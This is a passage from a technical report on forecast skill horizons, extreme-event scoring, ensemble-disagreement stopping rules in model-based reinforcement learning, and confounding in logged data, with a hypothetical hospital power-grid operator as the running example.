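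A perfectly reliable ensemble is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the daily results can't be taken at face value either. Roberts and Vitart derived an equation that relates the ratio to the ensemble mean's correlation with observations, the spread-error ratio, and the ratio of the model's total variance to the real one. With unlimited data, some combinations of these numbers are impossible because they would require negative or imaginary variances. The measured combinations were impossible for most of the period after day 22, so chance must have distorted at least one of the numbers.

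For winter averages over days 16 to 45, the ratio was about 1.5 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 1.9), and Roberts and Vitart conclude that sampling noise alone doesn't explain the paradox in those years. But when they repeated the test with 3,120 start dates from 1959 to 2023, the ratio was about 1 for both daily values and monthly averages. Those forecasts had only 10 members and a coarser grid. The coarser grid probably didn't cause the change, since 100-member forecasts on the same grid gave the high ratio again for the original 80 dates. Either chance played a large part in the original result, or the forecasts behaved differently in 2001–2020 than over the longer period.

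Simulations in the same study show that a small sample can easily produce a false paradox. In a perfectly reliable 100-member ensemble with a true correlation of 0.2, the ratio exceeds 1.5 about a third of the time with 30 start dates, but only about 5% of the time with 300. This is a serious problem for long-range forecasts, which often have few independent start dates. But small samples don't explain every case. Roberts and Vitart cite an earlier analysis of the UK Met Office's seasonal forecasts that found, with over 99% certainty, that the predictable signal was too weak.

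### Which disagreements are informative

If the potential horizon is much longer than the measured one, the ensemble is missing a source of error or the model's long-run variance is wrong. Such a gap is strong evidence against relying on spread, provided the backtest has enough start dates to detect small amounts of skill. It doesn't show that better observations could close the gap. Modellers can check for the problem in learned weather models by repeating the perfect-model experiment with perturbations 10 and 100 times smaller. If each reduction adds the same number of days, the potential horizon mostly reflects the perturbation size they chose.

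A measured horizon longer than the potential one is weaker evidence, because chance can easily produce it. Modellers can treat a randomly chosen member as the truth on each start date and count how often a gap that large appears. If such gaps are common, the measured one is little evidence about the model. If they are rare and the measured gap persists on new start dates, the ensemble probably underestimates how predictable the real system is. Extra start dates help more than extra members, because more members can't reduce the chance variation in the observations.

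If the ensemble spread suggests a horizon of 30 days but the backtest supports only 10, the grid operator should keep the limit at 10. If the spread suggests 10 days and the backtest supports 20, the longer horizon may be right, but the engineers should confirm it on new forecasts before relying on it.

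## Rare and extreme events: why their horizon differs from that of average skill

Almost all of an average score comes from ordinary days, so a horizon measured with average CRPS is weak evidence about the rare days that matter for a harm bound. A model's horizon for extremes can be much shorter or much longer than its horizon for average conditions, depending on what causes the extremes.

### One climatology, two horizons

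Suppose that on 99.9% of days the load on the hospital's power line follows the autoregressive process from the scoring examples, with one step per day. On the other 0.1% of days, a fault elsewhere pushes the load to 10 standard deviations above normal. Any load more than 6 standard deviations above normal overloads the line. The faults occur at random, so the best possible model gives each day a 0.1% chance of a fault.

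This model's CRPS skill against climatology is 0.19 at five days ahead and stays above 0.05 for 10 days, so its horizon for average skill is 10 days. Its horizon for overloads is zero, because it gives them the same 0.1% chance every day that climatology does and so has no skill at any lead time.

A model trained on data with no faults, and which therefore assigned overloads zero probability, would get almost the same score. If the correct distribution is G, forecasting F instead raises the expected CRPS by ∫(F − G)² dx. Here F and G differ by 0.001 over about 10 units, which adds about 0.00001 to a score of 0.46, too little for any realistic backtest to detect.

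Suppose instead that overloads are just as common and severe but have a slow cause. Each one comes exactly 30 days after the region's reservoirs drop to a warning level. Half of these drops lead to an overload, and the model can't predict which half, so it forecasts a 50% chance of overload after a warning and zero otherwise. Its Brier skill score against the event's base rate is 0.5 at every lead time up to 30 days. Its CRPS skill drops below 0.05 after day 11 and is about 0.01 by day 30, so a forecaster who relied on the average horizon would discard 19 days of useful warnings.

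The storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 is a real but imperfect example of a slow cause. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a trough of low pressure that already extended over the northern Arabian Peninsula five days before the storm. GraphCast forecast heavy rain there eight days ahead. But one storm isn't enough to show that extreme rain is predictable for longer than ordinary rain.

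### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring only the days on which an extreme event occurred rewards forecasters who predict one too often. If overloads come from random faults, the best model gives a 0.1% chance of an overload on each of those days and gets a Brier score of 0.998, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who predicts an overload with certainty every day gets 0. Over all days, the best model scores 0.001 and the other forecaster scores 0.999.

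Scoring only the cases in which an extreme occurred rewards exaggeration, a problem statisticians call the *forecaster's dilemma*. It affects real comparisons. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, tested ensembles on land temperatures in 2022. In ECMWF's raw ensemble, 39–45% of the heat records that occurred were hotter than every member. A statistical correction cut this to 9–16%, about as low as the best learned model. But the corrected ensemble forecast too many records. Three days ahead, 0.72 records occurred for each one it forecast, counting a forecast 10% chance as a tenth of a record. When the researchers scored all days, the correction improved the Brier score for records by 14%, while the best learned model improved it by 24%.

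The remedy is to score every day but count only the part of the distribution that matters. The *threshold-weighted CRPS* is

twCRPS = ∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

where w(x) is 1 for values of x at or above a threshold t, and 0 below it. This is the same as raising every forecast value and outcome below t to t, then computing the ordinary CRPS. On days without an extreme, a forecast pays for any probability it placed above t. On days with one, it also pays for misjudging the size. The score stays proper as long as the forecaster fixes t without looking at the outcomes. The Brier score for exceeding t judges only whether the extreme occurs.

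For rare events, even useful forecasts have low Brier skill. Suppose overloads happen on 0.1% of days, and a model flags a tenth of days as high-risk, with 90% of overloads falling on those days. The risk on flagged days is nine times the base rate, but the model's Brier skill is only 0.007. Applying the 0.05 tolerance used for average conditions would set its horizon to zero.

A low penalty can also hide a serious error. With random faults, the model that gives overloads no chance has a Brier skill of −0.001, barely worse than the best model's skill of zero. Forecasters therefore also need to compare the number of extreme events that occurred with the number forecast. A single overload would show that this model's probability of zero was wrong.

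A new record exceeds every earlier value, so a baseline climatology made only of past values gives it zero probability. The base rate has to come from other data or from a statistical model of the tail.

### How many trials a small probability needs

If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

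p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. If one event occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. The table shows how many event-free trials each bound requires and how long they take if each trial is a separate 30-day period.

| Upper bound | Trials with no event | Years of 30-day periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 25 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 250,000 |

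The middle row is the limit in Dalrymple's example of a safety specification.

Overlapping forecasts don't count as independent trials. An operator who starts a 30-day forecast every day for ten years has 3,650 forecasts, but they cover only about 122 separate 30-day periods. The bound is therefore 3/122, or about 2.5%, rather than the figure under 0.1% that comes from dividing 3 by 3,650. If dangerous conditions tend to last a whole winter, ten years may contain only ten independent trials, and the exact formula gives a bound of 26%.

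Data from neighbouring places overlap in the same way. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) counted 162,751 heat records in 2020, but they note that one event can count many times because they defined records separately for each grid cell. Wessel and colleagues estimated their uncertainty by resampling blocks of five consecutive days, and a year has only 73 such blocks.

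The bound also applies to the average rate over all trials. An average of 1% could mean a 10% risk on a tenth of days and none on the rest, and an operator may be about to act on one of the risky days.

### Learned models on storms they have never seen

Climate scientists call an extreme event a *gray swan* if it is physically possible but so rare that it is missing from the record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created artificial gray swans by training the weather model FourCastNet from scratch without any samples containing a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or stronger. This removed 25% of the data, so they also trained a control version on the same number of samples, with strong storms included. They trained each version five times from different random weights and tested it on 20 Category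 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

The control forecast the storms' intensity fairly well over five days, but the version trained without strong storms did not. Its forecast central pressures barely fell below 980 hPa, whereas the researchers' threshold for Category 5 was 970 hPa (lower pressure means a stronger storm). When they started it from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken.

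Standard tests did not reveal this failure, because the two versions had similar skill for global weather, tropical weather and Category 1–2 storms. Ensemble spread did not reveal it either. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all of the control's 255 forecasts reached Category 5 pressure, while every forecast from the other version stayed above 980 hPa. The other version's members agreed because they shared a gap in their training data.

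The version trained without strong storms still predicted cyclone tracks about as well as the one trained on all the data, because large-scale winds mostly determine where a cyclone goes and those winds are not rare. A single storm can therefore have different horizons for its position and strength.

Strong storms elsewhere in the training data also helped. When the researchers removed strong storms only from the western Pacific, the model regained some skill there and matched the fully trained version on 3 of the 13 Pacific test storms. GraphCast's Dubai forecast may have worked for the same reason. Rainfall averaged over a box around the city reached 60 mm in 12 hours, and GraphCast forecast 55 mm five days ahead, although the highest value there in the training data was 33 mm. The training data did contain similar storms elsewhere with as much rain or more. GraphCast did poorly on events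 that were extreme even by global standards. FuXi, another learned model, forecast less than 33 mm for Dubai.

More recent models still have trouble with intensity. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues ran 15-day forecasts of 178 tropical cyclones in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026). In the 2025 season, Google's FGN model gave better probabilistic forecasts of position than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they scored. But at short and intermediate lead times, FGN tended to underestimate peak winds, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed closer to the reference.

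A model can score better on average near a storm and still predict peak winds less accurately. In the 2021–2023 tests, the learned model GenCast had a better CRPS (3–5% lower) than FourCastNet 3 around cyclones for most of the first nine days, but it underestimated peak winds by more for about the first six days. The tests included only storms that reached hurricane strength, so they can't measure how often the models forecast cyclones that never formed.

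Time steps can add to the underestimate. *Probabilistic Transformers* explains that the lowest of a few temperature snapshots can't be below the true minimum for the day. By the same logic, the highest of a few wind or load values misses any higher peak between them, even if each value is exact.

### Record heat: two studies with opposite rankings

Zhang and colleagues compared the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast. They defined a record as a value more extreme than any in 1979–2017 for the same grid cell and calendar month. Over all of 2020, most of the learned models had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times. For record heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at nearly all lead times, and the gap was widest in the first few days. The learned models forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost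 linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. They also tended to fail on the same events, so combining them would not remove the error.

Wessel and colleagues dispute what this shows. The learned models in that test issue a single forecast, trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes, and averaging smooths out extremes. Even a perfect forecast of the average would predict too few records, and would fall further short of more extreme outcomes. In the autoregressive example, five-day forecasts fall short by an average of 1.3 standard deviations on days that turn out 2 standard deviations above normal, and by 2.6 on days that turn out 4 above. Errors that grow with the size of the record are therefore not enough to show that a model can't extrapolate.

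That argument doesn't explain all of HRES's advantage. In a perfect ensemble, a single run would on average fall as far short of a record as the ensemble mean does, because it is a random draw centred on that mean. If HRES came closer, either it had another advantage, such as its finer grid, or the learned models had a real weakness. Zhang and colleagues also checked cases in which both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record, which avoids selecting by outcome, and HRES still did better.

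Wessel and colleagues avoided the mismatch between an average and a single run by comparing full probability forecasts from two learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 (based on FGN) and WeatherGen, with those from ECMWF's raw ensemble at lead times from 12 hours to five days. Three days ahead, the learned ensembles' Brier scores for heat records were 24% and 21% better than ECMWF's. Records occurred about 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext 2 forecast, and 1.48 times as often as ECMWF forecast. The FGN design is therefore well calibrated for record heat, although it underestimates cyclone winds. One reason may be that a record for one place and month is often an ordinary temperature somewhere else, so the training data include similar conditions.

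The ranking still depends on which data count as the truth. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational analysis, which contained 795,818 heat records in 2022. ERA5, the reconstruction that Zhang and colleagues used for most of their tests, contained 622,799, and only 317,268 were in both. When Wessel and colleagues scored the forecasts against ERA5, ECMWF's ensemble beat both learned models on records three days ahead. The learned models did better again, by 10% and 7%, when scored against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. The station result is the best evidence for the learned models, because neither trained directly on those measurements.

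Neither study measured a skill horizon for records. Both compared the models with ECMWF's forecasts rather than with climatology, and Wessel and colleagues stopped at five days.

### Partial remedies

**Extreme-value extrapolation** fits a curve to the largest values on record and extends it. For values above a high threshold, statisticians often model the chance of exceeding it by more than z as (1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ), where σ sets the scale and ξ the heaviness of the tail. Suppose 1% of days exceed the threshold and σ is 1. The chance that a given day exceeds it by more than 7 is then about 1 in 8,000 if ξ is 0.2, but about 1 in 17 million if ξ is −0.1. A hundred past exceedances are too few to tell these values of ξ apart reliably.

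The method also assumes that unseen extremes have the same causes as the large values on record. In the grid example, a curve fitted to ordinary loads would give almost no chance of an overload caused by a fault. Even when the causes are the same, the wrong curve can misstate the probability of extremes. Wessel and colleagues suggest that the corrected ECMWF ensemble forecast too many records because it used a normal distribution, whose tail was too heavy for record temperatures.

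Rare-event simulation estimates the probability of an extreme event with fewer runs than plain simulation. An algorithm repeatedly copies the runs that are heading towards the extreme, drops others, and adjusts the probabilities to compensate. For example, it can split a one-in-a-million event into six stages, each with a 10% chance. With 1,000 runs per stage and independent errors, 6,000 runs estimate the probability to within about 23%. Plain simulation would need about 19 million runs for the same precision. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) combines such an algorithm with a climate model and a learned emulator.

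This precision applies only to the simulator. If the simulator can't produce the extreme event, as with FourCastNet when trained without strong storms, more efficient sampling only makes a wrong estimate more precise. The cyclone study therefore suggests running these algorithms on physics-based models and adding the resulting storms to the learned model's training data.

A related method searches for a single extreme event. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made small changes to the starting state of a forecast of Hurricane Fiona, which had moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The altered storm turned west like Hurricane Sandy and reached a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. The result can help planners test their defences, but it doesn't give the storm's probability, and it depends on the model remaining accurate for a storm nobody has observed.

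Measurable precursors let engineers study a more common condition that precedes the harm. This assumes that the harm never happens without the precursor and that the link between them won't change. Even then, passively observing precursors takes as long as watching for the harm directly. If the precursor occurs on 1 day in 1,000, bounding the daily risk at one in a million requires showing that harm follows it less than 1 time in 1,000. That takes 3,000 independent precursors without harm, or about three million days of waiting. Precursors save time only if engineers can create them deliberately, for example by running 3,000 realistic tests of the grid under the dangerous load.

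## Reinforcement learning experiments: choosing rollout length from ensemble disagreement

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. *Model-free* methods learn only from real experience and often need a lot of it. *Model-based* methods also fit a world model to that experience, so that the agent can practise on imagined rollouts without collecting more. Errors build up along a rollout, so researchers have to decide when to stop it. Several groups have based that decision on how much the models in an ensemble disagree.

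The experiments show that disagreement is a useful stopping signal for training. They don't test whether the model's error stays below a stated level up to the stop, which a harm bound would require.

### How MBPO weighs model error against old data

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), on which much of the later work builds. MBPO trains an ensemble of networks on the agent's real experience. It then runs the model for k steps from states the agent has visited, picking a random network for each step. A model-free algorithm called soft actor-critic (SAC) learns from these rollouts. Because the rollouts start from real states, the agent can practise the late stages of a long task without the model having to predict the whole task. According to the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the training data often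 contains 5 to 20 times as many imagined steps as real ones.

Janner and colleagues derived a lower limit on the agent's real *return*, the sum of its future rewards with each step counting γ times as much as the one before. After some rearranging, the real return is at least the return from the k-step scheme minus

(2r/(1 − γ)²) × [γᵏ ε_π + k(1 − γ) ε_m]

Here r is the largest possible reward per step, ε_m is the model's one-step error under the agent's current policy, and ε_π is how far that policy has moved from the one that collected the data. Both ε_m and ε_π measure the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. As k grows, the ε_π term shrinks because longer rollouts make the agent less dependent on outdated experience, but the ε_m term grows because model errors add up.

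With γ at 0.99, the formula gives a best rollout length of about 11 steps if the model's error is 90% of the policy shift, and about 70 steps if it is half. If the error is larger than the shift, the best length is zero. The best length for training therefore increases as the old data become less relevant, even if the model's accuracy hasn't changed, so it can't be used as a prediction horizon.

The formula also doesn't give a practical guarantee. With rewards of at most 1, a policy shift of 0.1 and a model error of 0.05, even the best choice of k allows a shortfall of about 1,700, although no return can exceed 100.

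In an earlier version of the bound, Janner and colleagues knew the model's error only on the old data, so they had to assume that the error under the new policy could be larger by twice the policy shift. Under that assumption, the best rollout length k was always zero. They justified using the model by measuring how quickly its error grew as the policy changed, and found that it grew more slowly with more training data.

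Janner and colleagues tested MBPO on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. On a four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 simulator steps to match SAC's performance after 3 million. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training, but single-step rollouts preserved much of the benefit. They judged the Hopper model accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but the agent learned less well from these than from shorter ones. At 500 steps, the model was too inaccurate for effective learning.

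### A learned controller of rollout length

*Adaptive Rollout Length for Model-Based RL Using Model-Free Deep RL* (Bhatia, Thomas and Zilberstein, 2022) replaced the fixed schedule with a second agent that adjusted the rollout length while the first one learned. Every 10,000 real steps, the second agent could halve the length, keep it or increase it by half, up to a limit of 32. It based the choice on the number of real steps left, the current length, the first agent's average return, and the errors in the model's predictions of returns and episode lengths.

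The table shows average scores over 100 training runs on altered versions of two standard control problems. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Rollout length | MountainCar | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no model) | −188.9 | −151.3 |
| Fixed at 16 | −166.0 | −142.8 |
| Fixed at 32 | −170.0 | −148.1 |
| Falling from 32 to 0 | −166.7 | −148.0 |
| Rising from 0 to 32 | −168.0 | −144.6 |
| Rising to 32, then falling to 0 | −165.8 | −140.5 |
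| Learned controller | −160.0 | −130.7 |

Bhatia and colleagues observed that approaches generally did better when they shortened rollouts late in training, even though the model was more accurate by then. They suggest that the model becomes less useful once the agent has plenty of real data. On Acrobot, however, steadily decreasing the rollout length did worse than steadily increasing it, and they caution that the pattern may not hold for other problems. Still, this is another case in which the best rollout length doesn't track the model's accuracy.

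The controller measures the model's errors against real outcomes, which is sound evidence, but it sets a single length for all rollouts, even though a model can be accurate in some states and poor in others. Ensemble disagreement gives a signal for each state and requires no real outcome for comparison.

### MACURA: stopping where the networks disagree

Wu, Huang and Lv (2021) tried an early version of this idea in *Uncertainty-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*. They trained a driving agent with an ensemble of five models and shortened the rollout in proportion to the ensemble's variance. They assumed the model's error was also proportional to that variance.

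Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, developed a method called MACURA that checks disagreement at every imagined step. It works as follows:

1. MACURA trains an ensemble of networks on different random resamples of the agent's real experience. Each network predicts a normal distribution for the next state.
2. It starts many rollouts from states the agent has visited, and picks a random network for each step.
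3. At every step, it measures how much the networks' distributions differ, averaged over all pairs of networks.
4. After the first step, it finds the 95th percentile of this disagreement across the rollouts. It averages that figure over all rounds of rollouts so far and multiplies the average by a scaling factor to get the threshold.
5. While disagreement is below the threshold, it keeps the imagined step and continues. Once disagreement reaches the threshold, it discards the step and ends the rollout. No rollout can exceed 10 steps.

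When two networks predict a single quantity with the same noise σ and means that differ by d, the disagreement measure is d²/(8σ²). It depends on the gap between the means relative to the predicted noise. Two networks whose means differ by 1 unit, with noise of 1 unit, get the same score as two whose means differ by 10 units, with noise of 10 units. A limit on this measure therefore does not limit error in physical units such as megawatts or metres.

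The threshold also scales with the model's own disagreement, so if every disagreement in training were twice as large, the rollouts would still stop at the same points. On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, the threshold was high early in training and fell later. Frauenknecht and colleagues explain that rough data are good enough for learning a first policy, while refining it takes more precise data. A threshold that starts high therefore suits training, but a harm bound needs a tolerance that doesn't loosen when the model is poor.

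In the MuJoCo tests, MACURA learned substantially faster than MBPO and M2AC, an earlier method that also adapts rollout length to uncertainty. The difference was clearest on Humanoid and the four-legged robot. MACURA's final performance also matched or beat SAC's, which uses no model. Part of MACURA's advantage over MBPO and M2AC came from random noise added to its agent's actions for exploration, which the other two methods did not use in the main comparison. Without this noise, MACURA did considerably worse on Humanoid.

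Other changes to MACURA on Humanoid give better evidence about the stopping rule. Learning became unstable when Frauenknecht and colleagues fixed the threshold, and it failed when they substituted M2AC's measure of disagreement. Too high a scaling factor let the agent exploit the model's errors. Too low a factor also destabilised training, probably because the agent overfitted to a narrow range of imagined data. So the stopping rule can be too cautious for learning even when the data it keeps are more accurate.

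Frauenknecht and colleagues also proved a bound on return for rollouts that stay where the model's one-step error is small. The proof requires both the imagined trajectory and the corresponding real one to stay in that region. MACURA checks only the imagined trajectory, because the real one isn't available during an imagined rollout, and it uses ensemble disagreement as a substitute for error. In a test on a simulated pendulum with known equations, regions of low disagreement coincided with regions of low error.

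Using ensemble disagreement as a substitute for prediction error can fail on a larger system. Suppose all the networks slightly underestimate how fast the load on a power line rises. The predicted load stays within its usual range while the real load climbs. The networks predict from a familiar state at every step, so they tend to agree and the rollout continues.

### Longer rollouts since 2025

MBPO and MACURA pick a random network at each step. This adds the networks' disagreement to the real randomness of the environment, so imagined trajectories scatter too widely. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this with a method called Infoprop, which treats each sampled prediction as a noisy reading of the true next state and uses the networks' average and scatter to infer that state.

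Infoprop also estimates how much information about the real trajectory each imagined step loses. It ends a rollout if the loss in one step exceeds the 99th percentile of losses on real data, or if the accumulated loss exceeds 100 times the 1st percentile. MACURA keeps no running total, so it relies on its 10-step cap to limit accumulated error.

Infoprop allowed rollouts of up to 100 steps on Hopper, and these stayed closer to the real distribution than MBPO's 11-step rollouts did. In the main MuJoCo comparison, it performed at least as well as MACURA, and its average rollout was longer on every robot except the four-legged one. Learning was unstable on Humanoid, which the researchers attribute mainly to overfitting in the learning algorithm.

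Much longer rollouts can help even if the model isn't accurate to the end. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) studied *offline* learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed dataset. Its method, NEUBAY, stops a rollout when disagreement exceeds a high percentile of the disagreement on the dataset. Rollouts routinely lasted 64 to 512 steps. Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading methods that penalise unfamiliar actions, and it set new records on 7.

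The reason is that the agent estimates long-run reward by adding up the imagined rewards over H steps, then adding its own estimate of all later reward, multiplied by γᴴ. This estimate tends to be too high for unfamiliar actions. With γ at 0.99, its weight is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and less than 0.01 after 512. Longer rollouts therefore replace more of the estimate with predicted rewards, which helps if those predictions are less wrong than the estimate.

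There is also direct evidence that stopping rollouts on disagreement prevents harm to learning. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a planner that improves a policy trained with MBPO and ends a rollout when any two networks' predictions differ too much. Without this rule, the planner performed worse than the original policy on a simulated robot arm.

### Truncating the rollouts that train the model itself

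The methods described so far choose which imagined data an agent learns from. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, instead truncate the rollouts used to train the world model. Developers often train such a model to predict many steps ahead from its own outputs, so that it learns to handle its own errors. Early in training, however, the later predictions are so inaccurate that training on them wastes computation and can do little to improve the model.

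The model learns to predict the motion of ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, from about 6 million recorded steps. A shared recurrent network summarises the last 32 steps, and five heads each predict the next state from that summary. The variance between the heads' predictions measures their disagreement.

Training begins with 50 rounds of single-step predictions and 10 rounds of full 32-step rollouts. Near the end of this warm-up, Zymla and colleagues record the typical disagreement at an early rollout step and use it as the threshold from then on. The best version uses the second step. After the warm-up, training rollouts run for at least 4 steps and stop when average disagreement across the batch reaches the threshold. The rollouts lengthen as the heads come to agree, without a preset schedule.

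The table gives prediction errors on withheld data, averaged over three training runs. Errors are measured in standard deviations of the data, so always predicting the data's mean would give an error of about 1.

| Training method | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Rollout steps in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 32-step rollouts | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| Fixed 8-step rollouts after warm-up | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
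| RWM-U, an earlier method | 0.321 | 0.419 | 4,800 |
| Adaptive rollouts | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

Adaptive training used 72% fewer rollout steps than fixed 32-step training and had a 9% lower error over 160 steps. These two figures probably describe different points in training, because Zymla and colleagues count the adaptive method's computation only until it matched the fixed method's accuracy. Reaching the lower error of 0.389 therefore probably took more than the 924 steps they count. The fixed 8-step method had the lowest error over 32 steps but the highest over 160. Similarly, the weather network that was more accurate in week 1 was less accurate by week 3.

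Dropout worked poorly as a source of disagreement. At dropout rates of 10% and 40%, the rollouts never grew beyond the 4-step minimum. At 80% they lengthened, but the model was less accurate over 32 steps than the one with five heads. The dropout rate directly affects how much the predictions vary, so the measured disagreement depends on a setting that the developers have to tune.

To test what the disagreement signal contributed, Zymla and colleagues recorded how rollout length changed during the adaptive runs, then trained new models on the same schedule without checking disagreement. These models were just as accurate at every lead time. The benefit therefore came from starting with short rollouts and lengthening them at a suitable pace. Disagreement is useful for setting that pace automatically, but the result isn't evidence that it identifies the individual rollouts that are about to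 go wrong. Zymla and colleagues also say that the threshold is not meant to certify rollouts in deployment.

More accurate long forecasts didn't clearly produce better agents either. Policies trained with the adaptive model showed no clear difference in performance from those trained with the fixed-horizon model.

### Why networks trained on the same data can agree and be wrong

Ensemble disagreement is good at detecting missing data. Ni and colleagues showed this with two slot-machine arms and a dataset that contained no pulls of the second. Their networks disagreed roughly ten times as much about the second arm as about the first.

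Ensemble disagreement is much worse at detecting errors that every network learns from the data. Suppose a hospital's backup power line was in service throughout the training period, and the recorded state doesn't include whether the line is working. Every network learns that after a fault, the load moves safely to the backup. When the backup is down for maintenance, the inputs look ordinary, so the networks agree on the wrong forecast. More data from the same period would make them agree more closely without correcting the mistake.

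Resampling the data doesn't prevent the networks from sharing errors. Each random resample leaves out about 37% of the examples, which makes the networks differ where data are thin, but an event missing from the dataset is missing from every resample. The ANYmal-D model has another source of shared error because all five heads take the same summary of the past as input. If that summary omits something important, none of the heads can recover it.

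Shared errors matter more as rollouts get longer. Suppose each network's own error has a standard deviation of 0.1 per step, and all the networks also share an error of 0.05 in the same direction. If a rollout picks a random network at each step, and errors neither grow nor fade once made, the individual errors partly cancel and add up to a standard deviation of about 1 after 100 steps. The shared error adds up to 5. It grows from half the size of the individual errors to five times their size, while the disagreement at each step stays the same. Infoprop's running total leaves out the shared error because the method explicitly assumes that the networks' average error is negligible.

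A suitable test would be easy to run on simulated benchmarks. Researchers can restart the simulator from the same state, apply the same actions in the simulator and the model, and count how often the error exceeds a fixed tolerance before the disagreement rule stops the rollout. If the environment is random, they would compare the simulator's and the model's distributions over many repeats. The Infoprop study compared distributions pooled over many rollouts, and Zymla and colleagues compared average errors. Both comparisons can give good results even when a few rollouts have large errors.

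A few bad rollouts may do little damage to an agent that learns from thousands, but they could matter far more to the verifier in the grid example. If 2% of rollouts go wrong before the stop and each misses a power cut, the true probability of a power cut is 2 percentage points higher than the estimate, which is enough to exceed a 1% limit.

The grid operator can still use disagreement to shorten a horizon that a backtest supports. If the tested limit is 10 days and today's forecasts diverge sharply on day 6, stopping at day 6 is a sensible precaution.

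## Observation and intervention: horizons for outcomes the AI system causes

A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, so a backtest on past storms is fair evidence about future ones. But an AI system that runs a grid helps cause the outcomes its world model predicts. If the engineers measured their 10-day horizon while human operators ran the grid, that horizon applies to the grid under those operators and may not hold when the AI system runs it.

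Three things can go wrong when the AI system takes over from the operators. The system may often create conditions that were rare in the records. The operators may have had reasons for their actions that the records leave out, which makes those actions' effects look different from what they were. And people may respond to the system's forecasts or actions.

### States that were rare in the data

Suppose the operators rarely ran the hospital's line near its capacity, but the AI system does so every afternoon to save money. The world model was trained on few such afternoons, and its errors on them barely affect its average error on held-out data.

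The possible damage depends on a *density ratio*, which is how often a combination of state and action occurs under the new policy divided by how often it occurs in the data. Let e be the model's one-step error for a given combination. Then

average error under the new policy = average over the data of (density ratio × e)

If the ratio never exceeds 50, the model's average error under the new policy is at most 50 times its average error on the logged data, so an average of 0.0001 can rise to 0.005. This happens if the error is 0.005 in 2% of the logged cases and zero in the rest, and the new policy encounters only cases from that 2%.

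A new policy can shorten the horizon severely. Let the one-step error be the largest difference between the model's probability and the true probability of any event in the next step. The model's estimate of the chance of harm within H steps is wrong by at most H times the average one-step error. If the engineers can tolerate an error of one percentage point, they can look 100 steps ahead under the old policy but only 2 under the new one. They can't tell from the logs how much the horizon will shrink, because that depends on where the new policy will lead.

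For an action that nobody has tried, the ratio's denominator is zero, so the ratio has no finite bound. Two world models can make the same predictions for every logged case but completely different ones for what happens when the line runs above its capacity. Scores on held-out logs cannot show which model is right. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes the largest possible error wherever the data give no support, and stops imagined rollouts there. For a bound on the probability of harm, the largest possible error is 1. If a plan has a 0.5% chance of reaching an unsupported state within 30 days, the bound must rise by 0.5 percentage points, because harm might be certain from there.

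A model may have no skill outside its own data. Zymla and colleagues tested a released version of RWM-U, the earlier method in their comparison, on their recordings of the ANYmal-D robot. At every step, it did about as badly as always predicting the mean. They checked that this wasn't caused by how they had connected the model to their data.

### Past actions with hidden causes

*Confounding* occurs when something affects both the choice of action and the outcome. Suppose storms come on 10% of days, but the records don't show which days were stormy. A reserve line halves the risk of a power cut, from 20% to 10% on stormy days and from 1% to 0.5% on calm ones. The operators used the line on 90% of stormy days and 10% of calm ones.

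| Use of the reserve line | Risk in the records | Real risk if the AI system always does this |
|---|---|---|
| On | 5.3% | 1.5% |
| Off | 1.2% | 2.9% |

In the records, power cuts are about four times as common with the reserve line on, because the operators mostly used it in storms. A model trained on these records would learn to leave the line off and would understate the risk of doing so by more than half. On held-out days from the same period, it would be perfectly calibrated for both actions.

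The problem disappears if the engineers add the storms to the recorded state, but to do that they have to know what the operators were acting on, which may include a phone call or a hunch.

### When people respond to the forecast

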